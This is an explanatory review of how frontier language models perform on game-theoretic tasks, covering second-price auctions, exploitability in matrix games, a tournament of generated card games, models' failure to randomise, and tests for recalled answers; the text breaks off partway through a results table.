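# How reliably frontier language models solve game-theoretic problems, and what testing from outside can show

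## Games, auctions and what a test of a model observes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its problems range from small games written as tables of numbers to card games, auctions and markets. Researchers now give these problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Many of the problems have a provably best answer, so researchers can often easily check whether a model is right, but finding out how it reached its answer is much harder.

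Suppose a model bids for a buyer who values an item at $30. Each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey (1961) proposed this format in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, and economists now call it a second-price (or Vickrey) auction. The model bids $30, and no other bid could have left the buyer better off, whatever the rivals bid.

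At least three processes could have produced that bid, and the tester's record would show the same number for each. The model may have worked out the payoffs by comparing what the buyer gains or loses from bidding above or below $30 against each possible rival bid. It may have recalled a sentence saying that bidding one's value is the best strategy in this auction. This is standard classroom material and appears as a theorem in Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025). Or the model may have treated the bid as a spending limit and bid $30 because the buyer should pay no more than the item is worth, without considering the payment rule.

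The difference matters when the situation changes. If the winner has to pay their own bid, the best bid falls below $30, and a model that still bids the full spending limit can win the item but can't gain the buyer anything. Models already do this kind of work in trials. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites experiments in which models bid in an auction arena (2023), set prices and drift into collusion (2024), and bargain with people (2025). The second-price rule is also used in practice. As LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* explains, a basic eBay auction is in effect a second-price auction run over time, give or take the bid increment. Someone who gives an agent $30 and a list of auctions would like to know which process it uses before it meets an unfamiliar rule.

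### The parts of a game

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player.

A **player** is anyone whose choice affects the outcome. In the auction, the bidders are the players; the seller has fixed the rules and makes no further move. A **payoff** is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to a player. If the buyer who values the item at $30 wins and pays $22, their payoff is 8. If they lose, it is 0.

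A **strategy** is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation where the player might have to choose. "Bid what the item is worth" is a strategy for the auction because it gives a bid for any value the bidder might have. The $30 bid is only an action, the result of applying a strategy once. "Always bid $30" and "round the value to the nearest ten dollars" would have produced the same bid, so a single correct action doesn't show which strategy the model followed.

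A player using a **mixed strategy** chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the faces match, the first player wins $1 from the second; if they differ, the second wins $1 from the first. A player who plays heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3 is using a mixed strategy. Matching pennies is a **zero-sum game**, which means that the players' payoffs always add up to zero.

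A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads at random half the time. Against an opponent who does that, every strategy earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by switching. With any other pair of strategies, at least one player could gain by switching.

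A **dominant strategy** does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant. In the version on MIT OpenCourseWare's course slides, two players who both cooperate get 5 each and two who both defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting earns 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so a player can choose it without predicting what the other will do. Matching pennies has no dominant strategy, because the best face to show depends on what the opponent shows.

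### Why bidding one's value is dominant

The second-price auction also has a dominant strategy, and the proof is short. The table shows the $30 buyer's payoffs, in dollars, for three bids against four possible values of the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $25 | Bid $30 | Bid $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $28 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $33 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| $40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the middle column is at least as good as the entries on either side, and the general argument uses the same comparison. If the buyer's value is v and the highest rival bid is m, the buyer gains v − m by winning, because the winner pays m, and gains 0 by losing.

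- **Bidding higher, at some h above v.** If m is below v, both bids win and both pay m. If m is above h, both lose. The bids lead to different results only when m lies between v and h, where a bid of v loses and earns 0, while h wins at a price above the item's value and earns v − m, a negative number.
- **Bidding lower, at some l below v.** If m is below l, both bids win and both pay m. If m is above v, both lose. In between, a bid of v wins and earns v − m, which is positive, while l loses and earns 0.

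Ties do not change the result. When m equals v, winning and losing are both worth 0. When a rival ties with h or l, drawing for the winner can only hurt a bidder who bid something other than v. Osborne (2018) gives a shorter argument in *Solutions to Problem Set 2*, a University of Toronto course handout, using only two cases, a highest rival bid at or above v and one below it.

The argument works because the buyer's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, which depends on the rivals' bids. It holds however many rivals there are and however sensibly they bid. It does assume that the buyer knows what the item is worth to them, independently of what the others know, and prefers more money to less. Zhu and colleagues point out that attitudes to risk don't matter under these conditions, so a cautious bidder and a reckless one who value the item equally should bid the same amount.

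Dominance is a stronger property than equilibrium, as the same auction shows. Suppose Ann values the item at $30 and Bob values it at $20, but Bob bids $50 and Ann bids zero. Bob wins and pays zero. Ann could win only by bidding above $50, and she would then pay $50 for something worth $30 to her. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the item goes to the bidder who values it less. A tester who accepted any equilibrium bid as correct would have to accept Ann's zero, given Bob's $50. Using the dominant strategy as the standard avoids this problem, since nobody has to estimate what rivals will bid.

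It also makes scoring simple, because the error is the distance between a bid and the bidder's true value, and a perfect bid scores zero. Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders and drew each bidder's value at random from the whole-dollar amounts between $0 and $49. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, had an average error of −$0.49 when overbids could cancel underbids. Its average distance from value, over a somewhat larger pool of baseline bids, was $2.02. The first average was close to zero because many bids were too high or too low, and these errors largely cancelled out.

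### Exploitability

In matching pennies, a tester can judge the two players' probabilities of choosing heads but not a single action, since heads and tails are both fine choices. Exploitability measures how wrong the pair of probabilities is. It is the total amount the players could gain if each switched to their best reply to the other's current probabilities.

For a zero-sum game, write the payoffs as a matrix A. The entry in row i and column j is what the row player receives when the row player picks action i and the column player picks action j; the column player receives the negative of it. Let p be the row player's mixed strategy and q the column player's. The list Aq then gives the average payoff of each row against q, and the list pᵀA gives what the row player would receive, on average, under each column. The row player's best reply earns the largest entry of Aq. The column player's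 best reply holds the row player down to the smallest entry of pᵀA. Exploitability is the difference:

exploitability = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) build the formula from two regrets. The row player's regret is what their best reply would earn minus what they earn now, maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − pᵀAq. The column player's regret is pᵀAq − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ. The pᵀAq terms cancel when the regrets are added. Neither regret can be negative, so the sum is zero only when both are zero, which happens only at a Nash equilibrium.

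In matching pennies, the matrix has 1 where the faces match and −1 where they differ. If the row player chooses heads with probability 0.7 and the column player chooses heads with probability 0.5, then p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5).

- Aq = (0.5 − 0.5, −0.5 + 0.5) = (0, 0), and the largest entry is 0.
- pᵀA = (0.7 − 0.3, −0.7 + 0.3) = (0.4, −0.4), and the smallest entry is −0.4.
- Exploitability = 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4.

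The column player could collect that 0.4 per round by always showing tails, winning seven times in ten and losing three. The fault lies in the row player's strategy, yet the row player has no regret at all, since every strategy earns zero against an even mix. So a tester who scored the row player by winnings against this opponent would see an average of zero and conclude that nothing was amiss. Exploitability catches the lean toward heads because it asks what a better opponent would do with it. (The measure is silent on the opposite skill. An even mix is unexploitable and still earns nothing against someone who shows heads every time.)

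Published scores usually rescale exploitability. Nie and colleagues divide it by twice the payoff range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest entries of A, and count an answer as a success if the result is under 0.10. In matching pennies, they divide by 4. If one player chooses heads seven times in ten and the other plays an even mix, the exploitability of 0.4 becomes 0.1, and the answer just fails. This standard is looser than it sounds because exploitability can never exceed the payoff range, so the scaled figure can only run from 0 to 0.5. A passing answer may leave the players almost a fifth of the payoff range to gain.

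Nie and colleagues obtain p and q by having the model write out the probabilities for both players in one reply. The alternative is to have the model play repeatedly and count its choices, which takes many plays. A player that mixes perfectly evenly shows heads seven or more times in ten plays about 17% of the time, so ten plays do little to distinguish a correct strategy from the faulty one above.

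### Choice, stated reasoning and decision process

A tester may be able to see a model's choice, its stated reasoning and its internals. The **choice** is the bid, move or set of probabilities that the model returns. The **stated reasoning** is the plan or chain of thought that the model writes before or with its answer. The **internals** are the model's weights, which are numbers set in training that stay fixed in use, and its activations, which are numbers it computes for each input. The **decision process** is the computation in these internals that produces the choice. Roughly described, it could be working out payoffs, recalling a sentence or applying a spending limit.

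People often confuse the second and third of these, because reading a model's plan feels like watching it think. In the auctions of Zhu and colleagues, each model had to return a short plan and then a bid, separately marked in its reply. They describe the plan as an explanation produced before acting and "not a complete record of the model's computation". The plan is an output, like the bid, but it may still influence the bid, since a language model produces text piece by piece and each new piece depends on the text before it. Even so, a text can influence a decision and leave out most of what drove it. Researchers call stated reasoning **faithful** when it describes what actually determined the answer, and faithfulness has to be established case by case.

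One result from the same experiments is similar to the $30 example. Zhu and colleagues used keyword rules to sort 603 plans that GPT-5, a model from 2025, wrote for second-price auctions. About 55% contained a formal argument that bidding one's value is dominant, and roughly half of the rest contained a less formal statement that one should bid one's value. The mean bid error was $0.00 both with and without the formal argument. GPT-5 may have run the same computation every time and written it up at different lengths, or it may have sometimes derived the answer and sometimes recalled it. The bids are consistent with both explanations, and the plans are too, as far as one can tell.

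The wording of a test can also make its results harder to interpret. Some of the prompts in these auctions contained the advice "Think of your bid as setting your maximum price." This is sound advice under the second-price rule, but it nearly spells out the spending-limit process, so a model that bids correctly after reading it may only have followed an instruction.

A **black-box test** uses only the inputs given to a model and the outputs it returns. Plans count as outputs, so even a close reading of them is black-box testing. **Inside access** means access to the model's weights or internal activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this white-box access and also include the ability to train the model further. Researchers disagree about how much access outside auditors should have. Casper and colleagues argue for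 more than queries, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum.

Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for limited access to a model's interior, such as the probabilities from which it samples its next word. If a model playing matching pennies answers at once with a single word, the probabilities it assigns to "heads" and "tails" are its mixed strategy, so the tester need not estimate that strategy by counting repeated answers. They separately define "outside-the-box" access as information about how developers built and deployed the system, including its training data. For the $30 bid, the training data could show whether the model was trained on the textbook sentence, but not whether it used the sentence on this occasion.

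## The case that frontier models have a general ability to play games

A model can't recite the solution to a game invented after it was trained. If frontier models play such games well, they seem to be working out good play from the rules. GTBench (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and other test suites of that time couldn't support this argument, because they used fixed sets of known games and a model could do well by remembering what it had read.

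*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating new games. Its program builds card games from random numbers, and twelve models played one another in fifty of them. Three of the models were added in September 2026. If developers ever train on those fifty games, the program can produce more.

### How the generator builds a game

The program assembles each game from modules, such as a deal, a round of betting, a peek at the opponent's cards, a swap, an auction or a secret simultaneous choice. It arranges the modules into phases, makes some phases conditional, and sets the deck, stakes and scoring. A whole-number seed determines all these random choices, so anyone with the seed and the stored settings can rebuild the same game. Each module has its own rules in English, and the program joins these into the rulebook that the players read. Rulebooks range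 from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters.

All the games are zero-sum, with two players and hidden cards. The simplest resemble Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game that Harold Kuhn analysed in 1950.

Random assembly also produces many bad games. The program therefore plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves, and rejects it if it runs too long, heavily favours one seat or has too many phases that rarely occur. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues then picked the fifty that differed as much as possible on a preliminary set of complexity measures.

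### An example: seed 4643

Two players, Alice and Bob, use eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and of hearts. Each starts with 10 chips, puts 3 into the pot and receives three cards. The other two cards stay in the deck.

1. **Secret roles.** Alice gets a role if her cards are all of one suit. Bob gets one if his are, or if he has at least two clubs. A role lets its holder see a random card in the opponent's hand.
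2. **First betting round.** Alice may bet any number of her chips. Bob then matches the bet or folds, which gives Alice the pot. If Alice doesn't bet, Bob may.
3. **Second betting round.** This happens only if both players have more than 3 chips left. Each may first peek at an opposing card, with a 50% chance of paying 1 chip for it. Each then draws a card, the player with more chips gets a further secret peek, and they bet again, 1 chip at a time.
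4. **Extra phases.** If either player holds a pair, both secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", and a list of outcomes determines who pays whom. If Alice holds a king, each player may swap a random card with the other.
5. **Showdown.** The higher total takes the pot. Tens count 10, jacks 11, queens 12 and kings 13, but each king carries a penalty of 3 and a pair of jacks earns a bonus of 3.

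Habits from poker can mislead a player here. Two kings and a queen score 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 and lose to two jacks and a ten, which score 11 + 11 + 3 + 10 = 35. The second-round draw empties the deck, leaving each player with four of the eight cards. Each player can then work out which four the opponent has, so spending a chip to peek just before that draw gains nothing.

### Five measures of complexity

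Shadarevian and colleagues computed five measures for each game by simulating simple players, without any language models.

- **State space** is the number of different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Temporal contingency** is how far the comparison between a player's actions depends on things the player doesn't yet know, such as hidden cards and later moves. It is low if one action beats another by the same amount however the deal turns out.
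- **Opponent dependence** is how much that comparison changes with the opponent's strategy.
- **Precision** is the cost of a near miss, such as betting 3 chips when 4 would be best.
- **Information** is how much a player would lose by ignoring their own cards.

"Temporal contingency" reflects uncertainty as well as planning. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a one-move game in which a player bets on a coin they can't see. The game requires no planning but gets the maximum score of 1, because the better action depends entirely on the coin. Seed 4643 ranks high among the fifty games on temporal contingency and state space, and near the middle on the other three measures.

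### The tournament

Each model received the rulebook, and then a description of the current position before each of its moves. Paired models played each deal twice, swapping seats in between, so neither could benefit from better cards. Nine models played in April and May 2026. The three that joined in September each played only three to five opponents. The models played 20,206 deals, for a total of 40,412 matches.

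Ratings are in chips per game, so a model rated 1 higher than another should finish a game one chip ahead of it on average. The ratings add up to zero, so a model with a positive rating did better than the average of the twelve. In the table, asterisks mark the September models, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Model | All 50 games | All 50, without Llama | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
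| GPT-6 Astra* | +0.72 | +0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) | +1.52 (0.95 to 2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.41 (0.32 to 0.50) | +1.22 (0.88 to 1.57) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash* | +0.63 | +0.40 (0.20 to 0.61) | +0.74 (−0.23 to 1.55) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.35 (0.28 to 0.43) | +1.28 (0.96 to 1.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.18 (0.07 to 0.29) | +0.72 (0.28 to 1.20) |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | +0.45 | +0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | +1.10 (0.58 to 1.64) |
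| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.15 | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.01) | +0.11 (−0.23 to 0.45) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.09) | −0.26 (−0.61 to 0.07) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.35 (−0.44 to −0.27) | −0.10 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.66 (−0.74 to −0.58) | −1.07 (−1.41 to −0.74) |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.79 (−0.88 to −0.70) | −1.22 (−1.62 to −0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | left out | −4.05 (−4.46 to −3.61) |

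(The +0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the value that makes the first column add up to zero.)

Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead, but their order is uncertain. For example, Astra's interval in the middle column contains all of GPT-5.4's. The gap between the leaders and the rest is much clearer. It remained in later reruns with corrected rulebooks and software, in which no model moved by more than one rank.

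The gap between the top and bottom models grows from 3.3 chips on all fifty games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, accounts for much of both figures, but the gap between Astra and Qwen 3.5 also grows, from 1.27 chips to 2.74. Some of the widening comes from how Shadarevian and colleagues defined "hardest". They used a weighted mix of the five measures and chose the weights that best separate the models. The effect of this choice is small, since the spread was still 5.2 chips when they set the weights on half the games and applied them to the other half. Larger stakes account for more of the widening. In raw chips, the spread on the hardest games is 1.69 times the spread on all fifty, but after adjusting for stakes it is 1.35 times, or 1.12 times on the most conservative adjustment.

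Two other results fit the idea of a general skill. First, a model that relied on remembered fragments might do well in one game and badly in a similar one. Llama's results varied in this way, and Qwen's did to a lesser degree, while the frontier models' results stayed closer to what similar games would predict, though the data can't resolve small differences. Second, on 25,489 prompts that at least two models answered in identical form, models of similar strength agreed with each other more often than other pairs did, but models from the same company did not. Strong models seem to converge on good moves rather than on quirks of one company's training.

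### Play against an exact equilibrium

A ranking only compares models with each other, so the top model may still play badly. For an absolute standard, Shadarevian and colleagues computed a Nash equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. Most of the others are too large to solve on one machine. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against an opponent that followed the equilibrium strategy.

The best possible average result against such an opponent is to break even in a zero-sum game where both sides play both seats. Five frontier models broke even, with an average result of −0.004 chips per deal and an interval from −0.24 to +0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

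Shadarevian and colleagues also scored 66,306 individual decisions from the tournament, in 24 of the solved games. They measured regret for each decision rather than for a whole strategy. A decision's regret is the number of chips the player gives up by not taking the best available action, assuming that both sides play the rest of the deal at equilibrium. If folding is worth −3 chips on average and calling is worth −5, calling has a regret of 2 chips and folding has a regret of zero. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. For frontier models as a group, the share of decisions with zero regret fell from 98% on the easiest third of the games to 93% on the hardest third. For the weakest models, it fell from 89% to 69%.

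These percentages overstate the models' skill, because many of the decisions are easy. In about 29,000 of the 66,306 decisions, a move that the equilibrium strategy never uses would have been just as good. The 89% that the weakest models scored on easy games is a fairer baseline than zero.

Zero regret also doesn't mean that a model plays the equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies, heads and tails earn the same against an even mix. Likewise, all the actions a player mixes among in any equilibrium must earn the same, or the player could gain by choosing the better ones more often. Each of them therefore has zero regret, and a model that always picks the same one does as well against an equilibrium opponent as a model that mixes. A different opponent who noticed the habit could exploit it.

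Seed 4968, a small game with a jack, a queen and a king, shows the difference. Both players know who holds the queen, so a player with the queen who faces a bet knows that the bettor holds the jack or the king. At equilibrium, the bettor always bets the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. So 9 in 22 bets are bluffs, and at that rate calling and folding with the queen are worth the same. GPT-5.4 folds the queen, which has no regret by the equilibrium standard and was the right choice in the tournament, where bettors almost always held the king. Astra bluffs with the jack, which has no regret either, but Llama always calls with the queen, and each bluff against it cost Astra six chips. Astra finished 0.95 chips below average on this game.

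### Failure to randomise

Frontier models rarely choose randomly between moves when the equilibrium strategy requires it. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at points in the solved games where it does. GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium proportions. Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points.

An opponent who knew exactly how a model behaves at these points could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal against Astra, 0.06 on average against the top tier, and 0.13 against the weakest models. These figures assume that the model plays every other decision at equilibrium, so they leave out whatever an opponent could win from the model's other mistakes.

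The same failure has larger consequences in another game. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a version of matching pennies in which the row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match, while the column player chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. The row player earns extra for matching on Top. The column player earns 2 units for a mismatch and 1 for a match. If the row player chooses Top with probability p, the column player earns p + 2(1 − p) on average from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal when p is one half, so the row player should choose Top half the time, however large the extra prize is.

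The six models that Foster tested responded to the size of the prize instead. When it was eight times the base amount, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People did much the same in the experiment by Goeree and Holt (2001) from which Foster took the game, where 96% chose Top. When the prize gave no reason to prefer either action, the models nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so the averages were near one half and the models looked as if they were mixing.

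The models had usually done the mathematics. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies, and in all those from two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then gave reasons for choosing one action. One reply gave a coin flip as the equilibrium strategy, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Choosing this way is reasonable in a single game against a stranger, but it becomes a weakness when thousands of copies of the same model reason the same way and an opponent has seen some of them play.

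Choosing a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move, is a separate problem from carrying it out. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to answer "1" with 49% probability and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, made essentially no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separated the decision to randomise from the task of producing randomness. Stronger models chose to randomise more when told in the prompt that uniform random play was the equilibrium, but not reliably.

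A random-number tool fixes most of the second problem. When Foster told models which probabilities to use, their average error was 15 to 19 percentage points without the tool and 1 to 3 points with it, which is about the error that chance alone would produce. In the game itself, models had to decide whether to use the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna usually did, and an opponent could then gain no measurable advantage over them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, third in the GENSTRAT tournament, used it in only 38% of decisions when the prize was largest. Against Gemini and the three open models, an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium.

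Card games probably hide the failure to randomize because the deal supplies some randomness. A player who always bets with a queen and never with a ten is still hard to predict, since the opponent can't see the card. Matching pennies has no deal, so players have to randomize their own choices. The results therefore support a general ability to calculate good play much more strongly than a general ability to carry it out.

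### Opponents with a known strategy

The results hardest to explain as recall come from games against programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B each wrote complete strategies for both seats of 20 of the games, and Shadarevian and colleagues had the game software play them. The model playing against one of these programs could read the program's full strategy in some matches but not in others played on the same deals. A model that reads the strategy has to find the best reply to it, and no text from before the game existed could contain that reply.

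Reading the strategy added 0.72 chips per game, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues computed the best and worst possible replies exactly and scored the models on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Luck in the deals can push a score slightly above 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the strategy and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 with it and 0.71 without. Llama scored 0.53 in both cases.

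This is good evidence that the stronger models compute something from what they read. But it covers only five games, all small enough to solve, and the result isn't specific to frontier models. Gemma 4 31B, which was about average in the tournament, scored 0.97 when shown the strategy.

More time to think should also help models more if they calculate their moves than if they remember them. Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in four model families, on identical deals against the same opponents. All four won more chips with high effort, with gains ranging from 0.06 per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was statistically significant, and it rests on three games, so this is weak evidence that models calculate.

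### Predicting results in other games

If the tournament measured a general skill, models should rank similarly in other kinds of games. Shadarevian and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

The researchers first drew ten new games from the betting-game generator and predicted each model's strength before any match. Their predictions had a 0.96 correlation with the results. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. They then built six games outside the betting-game generator: three card games, a board game in which players see only part of the board, a market in which two sellers compete repeatedly, and a contract negotiation. When ten models played these games, the correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and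 was 0.95 for all six combined.

The tournament ranking might only reflect general quality, since a model that is better at everything would also be better at games. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. LMArena scores alone had a correlation of 0.72 with results on the six new games. With those scores held fixed, the tournament ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the results, although with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The test they had planned in advance used three of the six games and gave a correlation of 0.98.

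So the tournament measures something that LMArena doesn't, though it need not be specific to games. People's votes on chat answers reward style and helpfulness as well as reasoning, and a leaderboard for mathematics or programming might account for more of the pattern. The correlations also concern only the order of the models, and ten models can keep the same order in a negotiation that they all handle badly.

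### What a new game rules out

The near-perfect record against equilibrium play comes mostly from the easier games. Shadarevian and colleagues could score the frontier models' decisions exactly in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, because the rest were too large to solve. Astra beats weaker models on the larger games, where the models differ most, but the evidence can't show how far it falls short of the best play.

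Each match is also a single deal, and the models keep no memory between matches, so a model never has to learn how its opponent plays or hide its own habits from an opponent who is learning. This leaves out much of what makes repeated auctions and markets difficult. The frontier models' lead over the weakest models is about 1.9 chips per game larger in the games with the highest temporal contingency than in those with the lowest, but it shrinks in games with more opponent dependence. Since temporal contingency includes uncertainty about hidden cards, the frontier models may mainly be better at working out odds, which is a general and useful ability but falls short of skill at anticipating other players.

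The deeper objection is that a model can play a new game well by using habits from familiar ones. No model could have memorised the solution to seed 4643, but one could do quite well by applying a rule of thumb from poker, such as "don't call a bet with a weak hand". Much of the difference between strong and weak models comes from how well they apply such rules. Weak hands account for 56% of the weakest models' deficit against the top six, and calling a bet with one is the most damaging single error.

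Shadarevian and colleagues partly answer whether the models won by recognising poker. If the models did, the ranking should be clearest in the games closest to Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, another small version common in research. Once the researchers controlled for the five complexity measures, distance from these games made no noticeable difference. Without that control, the frontier models' lead was larger in the games further from poker. Rules about weak hands would also be of little use in the board game and the negotiation.

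Work on another set of unfamiliar games gives some support to each side. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new, and asked models to judge who would win before anyone played. Answers were on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In the 78 games where the researchers could estimate the correct answer, GPT-5 came within half a point of it 88% of the time, compared with 69% for people who were new to the games. GPT-5 therefore drew fairly accurate conclusions from rules it was unlikely to have seen. But the researchers also read the reasoning of open models such as DeepSeek R1, and found that these models simulated play less often than they drew analogies with other games or used other shortcuts. R1 was right only 64% of the time, so its reasoning is weak evidence of how GPT-5 reached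 its better answers.

A rule of thumb that works across poker variants, board games and negotiations would be a fairly general ability. The disagreement is about what happens when the rule is wrong, as it is in seed 4643 for anyone who treats the kings as high cards. Shadarevian and colleagues sorted their games by how different they are from poker, not by whether a poker player's instincts would lose.

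## The case that correct answers come from recall of familiar games

Some researchers think models succeed at famous games mainly by remembering the answers, so they expect models to do badly in games where following familiar instincts loses. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in textbooks, lecture notes and many online discussions, usually with its solution. A model could learn to associate the name with "defect" without comparing payoffs. Researchers call the presence of a test's answers in the training text **contamination**. Nie and colleagues argue that it affects every benchmark built on named games. They say the solutions to these games have appeared thousands of times in training data.

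This view makes a prediction. If a model calculates, its choice should follow the payoffs, whatever anyone calls the game. If it recalls, its choice should follow the name, or whatever else makes the game look familiar, even after someone changes the payoffs. (A bidder who applies a first-price formula in a second-price auction makes the same kind of mistake.)

### Recognising a familiar game

Models can clearly reproduce material from the game theory literature. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) asked a model for the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, and it gave the textbook answer of playing each move one third of the time. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have extensive knowledge of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. The researchers noticed this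 when they used one of the models to help write their code.

Newer models can also recognise a game inside a story. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) contains 1,535 scenarios based on standard games, and frontier models classify the type of game very accurately. Models that are better at this are also better at finding Nash equilibria. Recall would produce that correlation, but so would general ability, since a stronger model should do better at both tasks.

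A model may recognize a famous game even when the moves have neutral labels. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, some from early 2026, on 38 standard games. The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt labeled the moves Option J and Option F but kept the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In the sample replies that Affonso prints, the models still use the words "cooperate" and "defect", which they must have supplied themselves.

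The models recognised the game but still played it differently. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Such differences in style are weak evidence of reasoning, because two models could recall different parts of the literature, which recommends defecting in a single game but starting by cooperating in a repeated one. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* counts them as strong evidence, presumably because it assumes that models that had memorised the same literature would play alike.

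### The same name with different payoffs

A more direct test is to keep the game's name and change the payoffs. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, did this with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo. In the usual iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate serve one year in prison each, and two who defect serve three. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator serves five. Ong swapped "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules, so that two defectors served one year each, and recorded the first move in 20 runs of each version.

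When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo chose "cooperate" in every run, before and after the payoff swap. When the prompt said only "a game" but kept the words "cooperate" and "defect", GPT-4o switched to "defect" in 70% of runs if it answered directly and in 35% if it reasoned first. Its written reasoning got some of the new payoffs right but still let the lone defector go free, as in the usual game. Mistral-Nemo barely changed. When the prompt renamed the moves X and Y and didn't mention prisoners, both models responded strongly to the swap. GPT-4o, reasoning first, chose Y in 5% of runs before the swap and in every run after it.

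After the swap, "cooperate" has the payoffs that "defect" used to have, so it is the dominant action in a single round and choosing it isn't a mistake in itself. The evidence for recall is that GPT-4o chose the opposite action when it faced equivalent payoffs under neutral labels.

### Random matrices without names

Nie and colleagues tested the model on random games instead of familiar ones. They filled square matrices with random integers from −9 to 9, gave the model only the numbers, and required a mixed strategy for each player. They used 50 matrices of each size and collected four answers per matrix. They counted a matrix as solved if the best of the four answers had a scaled exploitability below 0.10.

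Nie and colleagues' main model was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. The table compares the untuned model, which had no extra training on matrix games, with two simple rules and with versions the team trained on 2×2 and 3×3 matrices. The figures for the trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
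| Untuned model, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Equal probability for every action | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Safest single action for each player | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on a solver's answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained with an exploitability reward | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

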